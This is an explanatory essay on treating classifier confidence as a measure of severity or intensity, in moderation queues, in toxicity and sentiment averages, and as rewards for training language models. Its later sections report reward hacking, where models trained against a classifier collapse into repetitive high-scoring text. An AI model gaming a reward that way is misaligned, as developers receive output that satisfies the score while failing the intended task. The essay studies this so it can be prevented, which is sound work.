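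| Comment | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild insult | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B, possible threat | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 |

Sorting by probability puts A first. Sorting by expected severity, the product in the last column, puts B first by a wide margin.

Suppose a queue holds 100 comments of each kind, and the reviewers have time for only 100 in total. If they start with the highest probabilities, they find about 98 violations with a total severity of 98. If they start with the highest expected severity, they find about 40 violations, but with a total severity of 400. A manager who judged the team by the share of reviews that found a violation would prefer the worse order.

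Multiplying probability by severity assumes that a severity of 10 is ten times as bad as a severity of 1. Ranking B above A doesn't require that exact ratio, since B comes first as long as it is more than 0.98/0.40, or 2.45, times as severe as A. But the ratios between severity scores do have to be meaningful. Azure's levels are ordered, and Microsoft doesn't claim that level 6 is twice as bad as level 3. If A were the remark about slapping people, at level 3, and B the plan to bomb a hospital, at level 7, the products would be 2.94 and 2.8, and the remark about slapping would come first.

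Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives a formula for the total impact of bad content, which multiplies the number of views by the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but on comparing the severity of terrorist propaganda with that of images of child sexual abuse, Facebook wrote that "we can't numerically compare their impact". It could only sort harms into categories and set priorities among them.

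A platform that multiplies probability by severity anyway has to choose a harm weight for each severity level. These weights are policy judgements, and the platform should check whether other reasonable weights would change the order of the queue much. It also needs a calibrated probability and a severity score that assumes the violation is real. If a service already lowers its severity score for uncertain cases, multiplying by the probability counts the same uncertainty twice. Comment B would then get 0.40 × 4, or 1.6, instead of 4.

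AssemblyAI's *How do content moderation severity scores work* describes a system for audio transcripts that returns a probability for each of three severity levels. A platform can use these probabilities to calculate an expected severity without treating any one level as certain. If it gives low, medium and high severity weights of 1, 3 and 10, a transcript with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected severity of 0.5 + 0.9 + 2.0, or 3.4. The platform still has to use its judgement to choose the weights.

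A simpler approach is to sort by severity level first. Stream's *Confidence scores*, part of a course for moderators, advises reviewing items marked "critical" or "high" before the rest, and notes that confidence scores don't indicate severity. Moderation API's *Severity score for content* (2025) describes a single score for sorting queues, which ranks illicit content above hate, and hate above swearing. This approach needs no ratios, but if it ignores probability, a post with a 1% chance of being critical is reviewed before a near-certain violation one level down. A platform can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum probability for each level.

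Reach can reverse the order again. If the platform expects 5,000 people to see comment A and 500 to see comment B, and each view does the same harm, multiplying by reach gives 4,900 for A and 2,000 for B. The insult now comes first because ten times as many people would see it.

### How Meta uses severity and confidence

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a moderation system that uses confidence and severity differently. The system may remove a post automatically if it rates the post as nearly certain to break the rules. It queues less certain cases for human reviewers, ranked by severity, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This resembles the calculation above, in which confidence determines automatic removal and severity matters most for review.

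Meta names the same three factors on its transparency website, where it defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. This is also a likelihood, but of harm rather than of a violation. For example, a post can be certain to break a rule against nudity but very unlikely to hurt anyone.

In January 2025 Meta changed both the severity of violations its automated filters target and the confidence they need to remove a post. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* is a transcript of the chief executive's announcement. Zuckerberg said that the filters had scanned for violations of any policy, but would now focus on illegal content and high-severity violations. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before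 removing anything. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta also planned to require agreement among several reviewers more often before removing a post.

Under the new policy, the filters would leave comment A up unless somebody reported it, even at a probability of 0.98. Comment B is severe enough to be covered by the filters, but a probability of 0.40 would be far too low for automatic removal. Meta would then stop the threat only if a reviewer saw it in time, so the order of the review queue matters more as the confidence threshold rises.

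In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It also reported that it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Higher confidence thresholds were one reason, but Meta had also switched off some error-prone systems and given other classifiers more information, so the effect of the thresholds alone is unclear. Removing less content can also reduce the number of wrongful removals, but that number leaves out the violations that a stricter threshold misses.

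### The case for confidence thresholds

Confidence is the right score to use for some tasks. A message either contains a phone number or it doesn't, so AWS returns a confidence score for personal information. Spam filtering is usually similar. For these tasks, a severity scale would add expense and another source of error without changing what the platform does.

The practical argument for yes/no labels on harmful content is that they take less work to collect. An annotator who only decides whether a post breaks a rule can work faster than one who also has to choose among eight levels, and the platform doesn't have to write and defend eight descriptions. Ordinary moderation also produces yes/no labels as a by-product, since reviewers decide every day whether to remove posts.

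A platform can also easily check a confidence threshold by taking a random sample of 500 posts that its filter removed and asking reviewers whether each one broke the rules. If 25 did not, about 5% of removals are wrongful, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Users and regulators can understand this figure, and if it is too high, the platform can raise the threshold. The platform has to repeat the check when the classifier changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number classified as toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw kept no changelog, and it announced updates only in a group that, by its own account, could not cover every one.

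*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* shows why such checks are useful and how many harmful images a cautious threshold can miss. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people grade 1,500 AI-generated images, then tested whether moderation services flagged the harmful ones at a threshold of 0.5. When OpenAI's service flagged an image as sexually explicit, it was right 98.2% of the time, but it caught only 30.4% of the explicit images. The sample contained about 180 explicit images, so the service correctly flagged roughly 55, wrongly flagged one other image, and missed more than 120.

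A lower threshold would probably have helped, because the service's scores separated explicit images from others well. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen explicit image scored higher than a randomly chosen other image 92% of the time. For self-harm images the area was 0.95, although the service caught only 14.9% of them at the 0.5 threshold. Someone who knew only that OpenAI's flags were nearly always right could easily have left the threshold unchanged.

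The error rates also depend on which levels of severity count as harmful. The annotators graded each image as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mild images as harmful for the main results. A recall of 30.4% could mean that the service missed mostly mild images, which would be a nuisance for a platform, or that it missed many of the extreme ones, which would be a serious failure. A platform could find out by having reviewers grade the violations in a random sample of all its posts, including those the filter passed, and reporting the share caught at each level. It would need extra posts from the rarest and most severe categories, but far fewer graded examples than it would take to train a new classifier.

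## Average toxicity and sentiment scores in research

Researchers who study online abuse or market sentiment often average a classifier's scores over thousands of texts to find out whether politicians are getting ruder or the news is getting gloomier. Hartmann and colleagues found 50 papers that used Perspective to study online discourse and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If the scores are calibrated, their average estimates the share of texts that are toxic, but not how toxic those texts are.

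### What an average estimates

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) give the example of 50 tweets that each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic. About 10 of them should be toxic, because 50 × 0.2 = 10. When the scores differ, the sum of calibrated scores is still the expected number of toxic texts. Dividing that sum by the number of texts gives the average score, which is the expected share of texts that are toxic, or prevalence, and doesn't measure how severe they are.

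Suppose a forum gets 100 posts on Monday and another 100 on Tuesday:

| Day | Posts scored 0.95 | Posts scored 0.01 | Sum of scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 mild insults | 80 harmless posts | 19.8 | 0.198 |
| Tuesday | 10 grave threats | 90 harmless posts | 10.4 | 0.104 |

The mean nearly halves, which is right as an estimate of prevalence because Tuesday has half as many toxic posts. But a chart labelled "level of toxicity" would show the forum improving on the day the threats arrived. If a threat does ten times as much harm as an insult, total harm has risen from 20 to 100.

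The mean also hides how the scores are spread. A hundred borderline posts that each score 0.198 have the same mean as Monday's posts.

### Recalibrating on local data

Raw scores can be far from the true probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. A random sample would have contained few high-scoring tweets, so they took 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. Five trained annotators then judged whether each tweet was toxic, and the majority decided its label. Tweets with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 chance of being toxic. Adding up the raw scores of 100 such tweets would give an estimate of about 70 toxic tweets, when only about 20 would be expected.

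Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a calibration curve to these labels. On tweets they had held back, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.25 to 0.06. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, where most tweets have low scores that leave little room for overestimation. The result also depends on the annotators, one of whom labeled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic while another labeled 103. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score twice as high does not mean the abuse is twice as strong.

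A simulation by Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, shows how raw scores inflate prevalence. In a set of 20,000 items, 20% belonged to the class. Adding up the raw scores gave an estimate of 39.68%, while scores recalibrated on a labelled sample of up to 2,000 items gave 20.40%. To see where the error comes from, let π be the prevalence, a the average score of items in the class, and b the average score of the rest:

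mean score = πa + (1 − π)b

In the simulation, a was about 0.83 and b about 0.29. The mean was therefore about 0.17 + 0.23 = 0.40, and more than half of it came from items outside the class.

A calibration curve can also go out of date, because the right probability for a text depends on the base rate. When Wu and Resnick raised the true prevalence to 60% and kept the old curve, the estimate was 52.63% with a strong classifier and 23.91% with a weak one. The true prevalence had tripled, but the weak classifier's estimate rose by only about four percentage points. Another method assumes that a and b, and the score distributions behind them, stay fixed, and finds the prevalence that best explains the new scores. Its estimates were within a percentage point of 60% for both classifiers, because the simulation satisfied its assumption. In a different simulation that violated the assumption, its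 estimate with the weak classifier was 97.97% when the true prevalence was 33.38%. Researchers seldom know which assumption holds, so it is safer to label some of the new texts as well.

Wu and Resnick also estimated how common toxic comments on news stories were in 2022, using 3,460 labelled comments from August 2021. Their estimates were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter and 12.93% for YouTube. Raw Perspective averages were much higher all year. They also dropped in May, when Perspective began to give many comments lower scores, although the comments had probably not changed. Using a separate calibration curve for the new version of Perspective removed most of the drop. Towards the end of the year, however, two estimation methods still ranked Twitter and Reddit in opposite orders.

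### Comparing raw averages

Many researchers only want to know whether toxicity went up or down, and a raw average can sometimes show this. If a and b stay the same, and a is larger than b, the mean rises whenever prevalence rises. These conditions are most plausible when the researcher compares the same kind of text, in the same language, scored by the same version of the classifier. Even then, the size of the change can be misleading. With the simulation's values of a and b, prevalence can triple from 20% to 60% while the mean rises only from 0.40 to 0.61.

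In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used Perspective to score 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress. On a 0-to-100 scale, the average score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, which they describe as a 23% increase in incivility. The Los Angeles Times' *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022) also reported a 23% increase in the "level of incivility".

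There is good evidence that the average rose. It also rose when Frimer and colleagues allowed for differences between politicians, and their other measures, which covered hate speech, uncivil words and swearing, generally rose too. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of incivility.

The 23% figure is much less reliable, because civil tweets don't score zero. Frimer and colleagues' examples of low-scoring tweets scored between 6.4 and 6.8. If civil tweets averaged 6.5 throughout and the average for uncivil tweets also stayed the same, the share of uncivil tweets would be proportional to the mean minus 6.5. That difference rose from 5.3 to 8.0, so the share would have risen by 51%. Neither percentage shows whether the uncivil tweets became more uncivil. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a later study of congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements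 of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

Researchers in this field have continued to use the score. Motte used Perspective's continuous score as the main measure of offensive communication in tweets that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2022. A language model provided a second measure, using a definition that excludes respectful criticism. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective to score posts on X from the 2024 presidential election.

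Comparisons between different kinds of text are riskier. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether average scores could rank three American news programmes. Two people rated each of 219 passages on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude. The raters found *Hannity* on Fox News the most uncivil, followed by *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and then *PBS NewsHour*. Perspective also scored Fox as the most uncivil, but it scored PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC.

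The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.51 for individual passages. Perspective detected the name-calling on Fox, but not the sarcasm on MSNBC. One passage that mocked the president's plan to declare a national emergency got 7.5 out of 10 from the raters and 0.12 from Perspective. Perspective also overestimated incivility on PBS, and Hede and colleagues found that it gave high scores to words that often appear in neutral news, such as the names of social groups. Averaging over more passages wouldn't solve this, because it cancels random errors but not errors that consistently favour one programme. The passages overrepresented uncivil moments, but the raters and Perspective scored the same passages, so the selection doesn't explain why their scores differed.

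Language can distort a comparison even when the content is the same. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. The translation may have softened some tweets, but Italian tweets got almost the same scores before and after translation. Nogara and colleagues write that the score has no absolute meaning. A ranking of countries by average toxicity could therefore put Germany near the top just because its users write in German.

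### Sentiment as a difference between probabilities

Sentiment averages have the same problem. Researchers often define sentiment as P(positive) − P(negative), as in the finance examples at the start. A lukewarm but clear sentence, such as "Sales were slightly better than last year", might then score 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94, while "A superb product from a disgracefully run company", which is strongly felt but mixed, might score only 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

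*Interpretable Machine Learning for Macro Alpha* (2025) describes differences near +1 between FinBERT's positive and negative probabilities as "strong positive sentiment", a description that would also apply to the lukewarm sentence. *Large language models in finance* (2025) warns against reading the underlying probabilities as the strength of the sentiment.

*More than Words* (2023) tracks financial sentiment by subtracting FinBERT's negative probability from its positive probability for each tweet and averaging the results. If the probabilities are calibrated, this average estimates the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones. That can be a useful economic indicator, and business surveys often publish a similar balance of optimists and pessimists. But the average doesn't measure how negative the texts are. A day with 80 mildly disappointing headlines and 20 neutral ones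 would score about −0.8, while a day with 50 headlines about a banking collapse and 50 neutral ones would score about −0.5.

Several studies have compared sentiment scores with human ratings of how positive or negative a text is. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026), 444 people rated 588 financial articles from very negative to very positive, with three ratings per article. The researchers used FinBERT to label each sentence, then scored each article by subtracting the number of negative sentences from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total. These scores correlated at about 0.75 with the average human rating, compared with about 0.70 for scores based on word lists.

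This measure counts labels and discards the probabilities, so confidence can't explain why it works. An article with more positive sentences probably reads as more positive, just as heavier AI editing leaves traces in more sentences. However, as with the severity correlation in Yadav's audit, much of this correlation could come from telling positive articles from negative ones, not from ordering the articles within each group.

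Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, tested classifier confidence as a sentiment score. They used the probability of the winning class for sentences classified as positive, minus that probability for those classified as negative, and 0 for those classified as neutral. The best classifier's scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.60 on 6,300 sentences from hymns, fairy tales, prose and poetry, and 0.65 on 8,870 sentences from sources such as blogs and newspapers. These results are respectable, since the correlation between two human raters of the literary sentences was only 0.63.

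But the scores clustered around −1, 0 and 1, while the human ratings were spread more evenly. This is partly because of the conversion. With three classes, the winning probability is always at least one third, so no sentence can score between 0 and 0.33, and a tiny shift from neutral to positive can move a sentence from 0 to 0.48. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one avoids this jump, but not saturation. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) found the same three clusters on Facebook posts, even though the classifier ranked those posts better than a method designed to give continuous scores. Such scores can be good enough for ranking texts, but their average mostly reflects how many texts fall into each cluster.

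### Toxicity averages for language models

For several years, a standard way to test a language model for toxicity was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. In the original test, a model continued each prompt 25 times and Perspective scored the continuations. The researchers took the highest score for each prompt, averaged these over all the prompts, and called the result expected maximum toxicity.

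Expected maximum toxicity uses the highest score among a prompt's continuations. That score belongs to the continuation that Perspective gives the highest probability of being toxic, which may not be the most severe, so the metric doesn't measure how bad the model's worst output is, despite its name. It also doesn't measure the chance that at least one continuation is toxic. If all 25 continuations have a calibrated score of 0.10, the maximum is 0.10, but that chance is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, assuming the continuations are independent. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of continuations, so results based on 25 and 100 aren't comparable.

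The results also depended on the version of Perspective. The rescoring that cut the number of toxic prompts by 49% also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers also used Perspective to filter training data. A model trained on the filtered text could learn to avoid the words Perspective recognises but still produce the sarcasm it misses, and so get a low average toxicity score.

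Because Perspective is about to close, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with openly available weights, reported alongside human labels. Developers can also use guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which classify responses against a written policy, or general-purpose language models as judges. These tools usually classify each response separately, so evaluators can report the share that break the policy, which is clearly a measure of prevalence. That share would halve if a new model replaced 20 rude answers per thousand with 10 sets of usable instructions for making a poison. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity would show that the remaining violations were more serious.

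## Classifier scores as rewards and selection scores

Besides averaging a classifier's scores, developers use them to change what a language model writes, either by training it to produce high-scoring text or by keeping only the highest-scoring texts. Both methods favor high scores, so any kind of text that scores higher than it should becomes more common.

### Training a model to raise a score

The Hugging Face tutorial mentioned at the start uses a common method to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. The language model writes a batch of texts, a sentiment classifier scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write texts like those with above-average scores. This cycle repeats many times, and the classifier stays fixed throughout. To make a model less toxic, developers use a toxicity classifier and reward low scores instead.

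The score gives no credit for grammar, variety or relevance. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output moves away from that of the starting model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes a text y, and π(y) is the trained model's probability, the penalty for that text is

β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The number β sets the penalty's weight. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. At 2 nats, a typical text from the trained model is about 7 times as likely under that model as under the starting model.

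*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued passages from books, and the reward was the logit of a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. As the model was allowed to move further from its starting point, the reward rose and the text became less natural.

### What the penalty changes

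The penalty also determines what the model would write if training worked perfectly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the highest possible average of reward minus penalty belongs to the model

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for text y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any model π, the average reward minus the penalty equals

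β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best model.

The ideal model therefore multiplies the starting probability of each text by a factor that depends on the reward, so it doesn't always write the highest-scoring text. Suppose the starting model can write only three reviews. The first is ordinary, and the classifier gives it even odds of being positive. The second is warm but subtle. The third is just "Great! Great! Great!" The table shows how often the ideal model would write each review under three training set-ups.

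| Review | Starting share | Score p | ln p, β = 1 | ln p, β = 0.1 | Logit, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.50 | 83.2% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Warm but subtle | 9% | 0.90 | 15.0% | 74.4% | 6.9% |
| "Great! Great! Great!" | 1% | 0.999 | 1.8% | 23.5% | 85.4% |

When the reward is ln p and β is 1, the factor exp(r/β) equals p. The ordinary review gets 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, the subtle one gets 0.09 × 0.90 = 0.081, and the repetitive one gets 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.541, gives the shares in the table.

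This is Bayes' theorem. The starting model supplies the prior probability of each review, and p is the probability that a review with that text is positive, so the result is the distribution of the starting model's reviews given that they are positive. Someone could get the same result without training by having the starting model write a million reviews, asking one person to label each, and keeping those labeled "positive". If people are equally likely to call a mild recommendation and a rave positive, this procedure keeps equal fractions of both, so it produces positive text without favoring strongly positive text. The training gives the same result only if the classifier is calibrated for what the starting model writes, and a classifier that learned from human reviews may not be.

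The average score rises only from 0.54 to 0.57, which a developer might find disappointing. Lowering β has a much larger effect. When β is 0.1, the factor becomes p¹⁰, which amounts to keeping a review only if ten people independently call it positive. The ordinary review nearly disappears, because each person has only a 50% chance of calling it positive, and the average score reaches 0.91. But unanimous agreement is evidence that a review is clearly positive, not that it is strongly positive, since readers can all agree that faint praise is positive. If β falls below about 0.05, "Great! Great! Great!" becomes more common than the subtle review, and at 0.01 it makes up more than 99.9% of the output.

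Using the logit as the reward has a similar effect even when β is 1. The factor is then the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 1 for the ordinary review, 9 for the subtle one and 999 for the repetitive one. Developers have a good reason to use logits, since probabilities saturate near 1 and their small differences give the training algorithm little to learn from. But with logits, a small gain in certainty near the top of the scale greatly increases the factor. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies p by 1.11 but the odds by 111.

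The strength of the praise can affect the results of these formulas only through p. Take the two reviews from the first section, "A good film, nicely acted" and the one by the viewer who still can't talk after the ending. Suppose they score 0.99 and 0.80 and the starting model writes them equally often. With ln p as the reward and β = 1, the ideal model writes the plain review 1.2 times as often as the emotional one. Lowering β to 0.1 increases the pressure towards "positive" and makes the emotional review rarer, so the model writes the plain one 8 times as often. With the logit as the reward and β = 1, it writes the plain one 25 times as often.

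The same thing can happen when developers train a model to be less toxic. The plain insult from earlier had a toxicity probability of 0.994, and the polite call to remove rights had one of 0.84. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is not toxic, and β is 1, the ideal model multiplies the insult's starting probability by 0.006 and the call's by 0.16. Both become rarer, and the average toxicity score falls. But the call's probability relative to the insult's rises 27-fold, so the remaining toxic text is more severe on average.

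### Training on the reward alone

Without a penalty, nothing keeps the model's output close to ordinary language. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from their sentiment experiment, the model continued quite different passages with nearly the same string of words, including "These These These" and "easily easily easily".

Korbak and colleagues used an even simpler reward, which was 1 if a sentiment classifier labelled a text positive and 0 otherwise. They trained a small version of GPT-2 in several ways and measured the share of texts labelled positive, the divergence from the starting model, and the share of distinct words within each text.

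| Model | Labelled positive | KL divergence (nats) | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17% | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Reward only | 100% | 80.07 | 0.27 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 98% | 5.98 | 0.85 |
| Distribution matching | 60% | 1.88 | 0.86 |

The model trained on the reward alone wrote texts that began with a few words of praise and then repeated "charm" until the 40-token limit. One of these texts appeared 87 times in 10,000 samples. The collapse probably happened because repeating "charm" gets the positive label every time, while subtle praise occasionally fails to, and no other part of the reward made up for the difference. Ever higher classifier scores can't explain it, because the reward was only 0 or 1 and didn't increase when the classifier's confidence rose from 0.9 to 0.999.

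In October 2026, Gromadskii, Li and colleagues reported a similar result in *IDRF* with a different kind of language model, a masked diffusion model, which starts with every word hidden and fills in the words over a number of steps, not necessarily from left to right. The model had learned to write Amazon fashion reviews of all ratings. They then trained it to maximise ln P(1 star), the logarithm of the probability that a frozen classifier gave to a one-star rating.

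One version was trained on the reward alone, and another also had a regulariser, a penalty that kept it close to the starting model. The table compares real one-star reviews with 1,000 texts that each version wrote in 32 steps. The last column gives a distance based on how the language model GPT-2-large would have to change to predict each set of texts better. Two samples of the same kind of text have an expected distance of zero.

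| Texts | Average ln P(1 star) | Average length in tokens | Distance from real one-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real one-star reviews | −0.950 | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| Starting model | −5.070 | 27.8 | 2.45 |
| Reward only | −0.008 | 126.8 | 28.81 |
| Reward with regulariser | −0.044 | 44.1 | 10.86 |

Of the 1,000 texts from the reward-only model, 906 reached the 127-token limit without ending. A typical one began "Total junk this this trash is junk!!!!!" and went on in the same way. In the median text, 66% of the words repeated an earlier word, compared with 9% in real one-star reviews.

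These texts are obvious and repetitive, as expected, but they are also long. Short texts written by people often score high because they contain little besides the telling words. A model can get a high score with a long text by filling all the available space with telling words. Its reward also didn't depend on finishing the review.

The generated texts score far above real complaints. Real one-star reviews average −0.950, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.39, so the classifier often had low confidence that they deserved one star. For the reward-only model's texts, the probability was about 0.99. Real customers tend to explain what went wrong, and some probably mention a good point or sound only disappointed. But the experiment doesn't separate confidence from intensity, because the generated texts are furious as well as easy to classify, and nobody rated how negative they were.

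Perplexity, a common check for fluency, would not have revealed the collapse. It measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. The reward-only texts had a perplexity of 76.9, lower than the starting model's 91.7, because repetition is easy to predict.

### How much penalties help

Many developers would reply that these failures are artificial, since they know not to train on the reward alone. The same experiments largely support them. With the regulariser, every review that Gromadskii and colleagues sampled came to an end, and the median share of repeated words fell to 14%. One review complains about a floppy hat bought for a work event, as a customer might. The classifier's probability fell from about 0.99 to 0.96, but the reviews were 2.6 times closer to real ones than those of the reward-only model.

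But they were still more than four times as far from real one-star reviews as the starting model's texts, even though the starting model wasn't trying to write one-star reviews. The regulariser's weight was only 0.01. If it worked like a plain KL penalty of that weight, the ideal model would multiply each text's starting probability by p¹⁰⁰. A review with p = 0.39, typical of real complaints, would practically disappear. This is only a rough guide, because the KL divergence is too hard to compute for this kind of model and Gromadskii and colleagues used a substitute. It does suggest that a model with a penalty can still be optimised much harder than is needed to make it write negative reviews.

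The penalised model in Korbak and colleagues' experiment mostly wrote readable text, such as thanks for a Secret Santa gift. However, 992 of its 10,000 samples were the same message, in which a newspaper thanks its readers for supporting journalism and offers them a digital subscription. The message is fluent and the classifier labels it positive, so neither the penalty nor the reward does much to discourage it, even though it does not express strong positive feeling.

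The set-up may have caused this repetition. Since 17% of the starting model's texts were already positive, a model could get a perfect reward by dropping the other 83% and leaving the proportions among the positive texts unchanged. Its divergence from the starting model would be ln(1/0.17), or about 1.8 nats. With a yes/no reward, the ideal model never diverges more than that, whatever the value of β. But the training procedure, taken from Ziegler and colleagues, adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, which was set to 6 nats. The procedure would have kept lowering β until the model drifted much further than the task required. A developer who sets such a target can avoid this by first checking how common the desired class is in the starting model's output.

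Distribution matching avoids the problem by first defining the desired distribution and then training the model to imitate it. The desired distribution was the starting model's own positive texts in their original proportions, which corresponds to conditioning on the class. The trained model stayed close to the starting model and kept its variety of words, but 40% of its texts were still not positive, a serious drawback for a developer who needs nearly all of them to be.

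A penalty that favours natural language does more to keep a model's text fluent than to preserve its meaning. Ziegler and colleagues found this when a coding error reversed a reward based on human judgements, while the penalty still favoured natural language. The model produced fluent, sexually explicit text, which their labellers had instructions to rate very low.

They also compared two penalised models meant to write happy continuations. One was trained on the sentiment classifier's logit and the other on a reward learned from people's choices between texts. Labellers preferred the second model's output in 77% of cases. This doesn't show how much of the difference came from using confidence as a measure of happiness, because the classifier had learned from product reviews and the labellers were judging fiction.

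A reward that measures degree can fail in the same way. Gromadskii and colleagues also trained a model to design DNA sequences that increase gene activity in liver cells, using the predicted amount of activity as the reward instead of the probability of a class. Without the regulariser, 99.3% of the sequences contained no thymine, one of the four bases of DNA, and only 37.8% were predicted to be accessible to the cell's machinery. With a regulariser weight of 0.2, 95.3% were predicted to be accessible, while predicted activity fell only from 7.68 to 7.22.

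Developers who replace a confidence score with a measure of intensity will still need a penalty, because the model could exploit the measure's errors even though the new reward targets the right property.

Stopping the training early also limits how far a model can drift. The developer has to decide when to stop by watching something other than the reward, which keeps rising as the text deteriorates. In the fashion-review experiment, perplexity would have been misleading too, but the share of reviews that came to an end would have given a clear warning. Gromadskii and colleagues tracked that share every 100 updates, but they compared the models only after 10,000 updates, so their results don't show how good the reviews would have been if training had stopped earlier.

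### Adding a second reward

Another remedy is to also reward some of the qualities that the classifier ignores. In *ZYN*, Gallego (2023) used a language model as the classifier, showing it a text and asking "Is this movie review positive?" The score was the probability of "Yes", with "Yes" and "No" as the only possible answers. To keep the trained model from collapsing into repetition, Gallego added the question "Is this text too repetitive?", rewarded the answer "No", and averaged the two scores.

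This seems to have worked. An independent sentiment classifier gave the reviews of a small GPT-2 model an average score of 0.59 before training and 0.99 afterwards. Judging by the reported averages, the probability of "No" to the repetition question also rose, from about 0.55 to 0.67. But that probability came from the same language model that supplied the reward, and the comparison was with models before training, so it is unclear how much the repetition question contributed.

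In a related experiment, some texts scored high on a question without having much of the relevant quality. When the reward was the answer to "Does this movie review sound professional?", one review scored 0.96 although it includes the sentence "The film has quite a deal of skill development". It is full of general praise, which may be common in reviews that do sound professional. When the question was whether a review focused on boring characters, a review that mainly attacked the acting and the script scored 0.75. Adding a question about repetition wouldn't correct either score.

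There is also some evidence that the probability of "Yes" rises with how strongly a property is present. Gallego asked a larger language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate how well each review fitted the question, and compared the ratings with the rewards. The Spearman correlations were 0.69 for boring characters, 0.68 for an amazing and thrilling plot, and 0.53 for sounding professional. These correlations are fairly strong, but they measure agreement between two language models and, like the earlier correlations, may partly reflect a simple distinction between reviews that have the property and reviews that don't.

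Gallego offers several versions of the reward, including the probability, a rescaled probability and the log-odds, and recommends choosing whichever works best for the task. This is sensible in practice, because training can be unstable when rewards are too large or too small. But the three-review example shows that the choice also changes which texts the model should ideally write. Two developers using the same question, classifier and β could end up with very different models.

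Gallego first tried using the language model's internal score for the word "Yes" as the reward, without comparing it to the score for "No". Training raised both scores together, so the reward went up without the answer becoming any more positive, and the model soon collapsed.

### Picking the best of several texts

Developers can also use a classifier's score without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n texts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gallego used n = 5 when testing models that write prompts for image generators.

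The probability of returning each of the three reviews depends on n. The method returns the ordinary review only if all n texts are ordinary, which has probability 0.90ⁿ. It returns "Great! Great! Great!" if that review appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of texts (n) | Ordinary | Warm but subtle | "Great! Great! Great!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
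| 20 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The method does roughly what a developer would want with 20 texts, but with 500 it almost always selects the one useless review. A larger n takes more computing power and, past a certain point, makes the result worse.

Only the order of the scores matters here, so the developer gets the same result from the probability, its logarithm or the logit. Recalibrating the classifier doesn't help unless it creates ties. A lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 0.4, and near the top of the scale tiny leads may be mostly noise.

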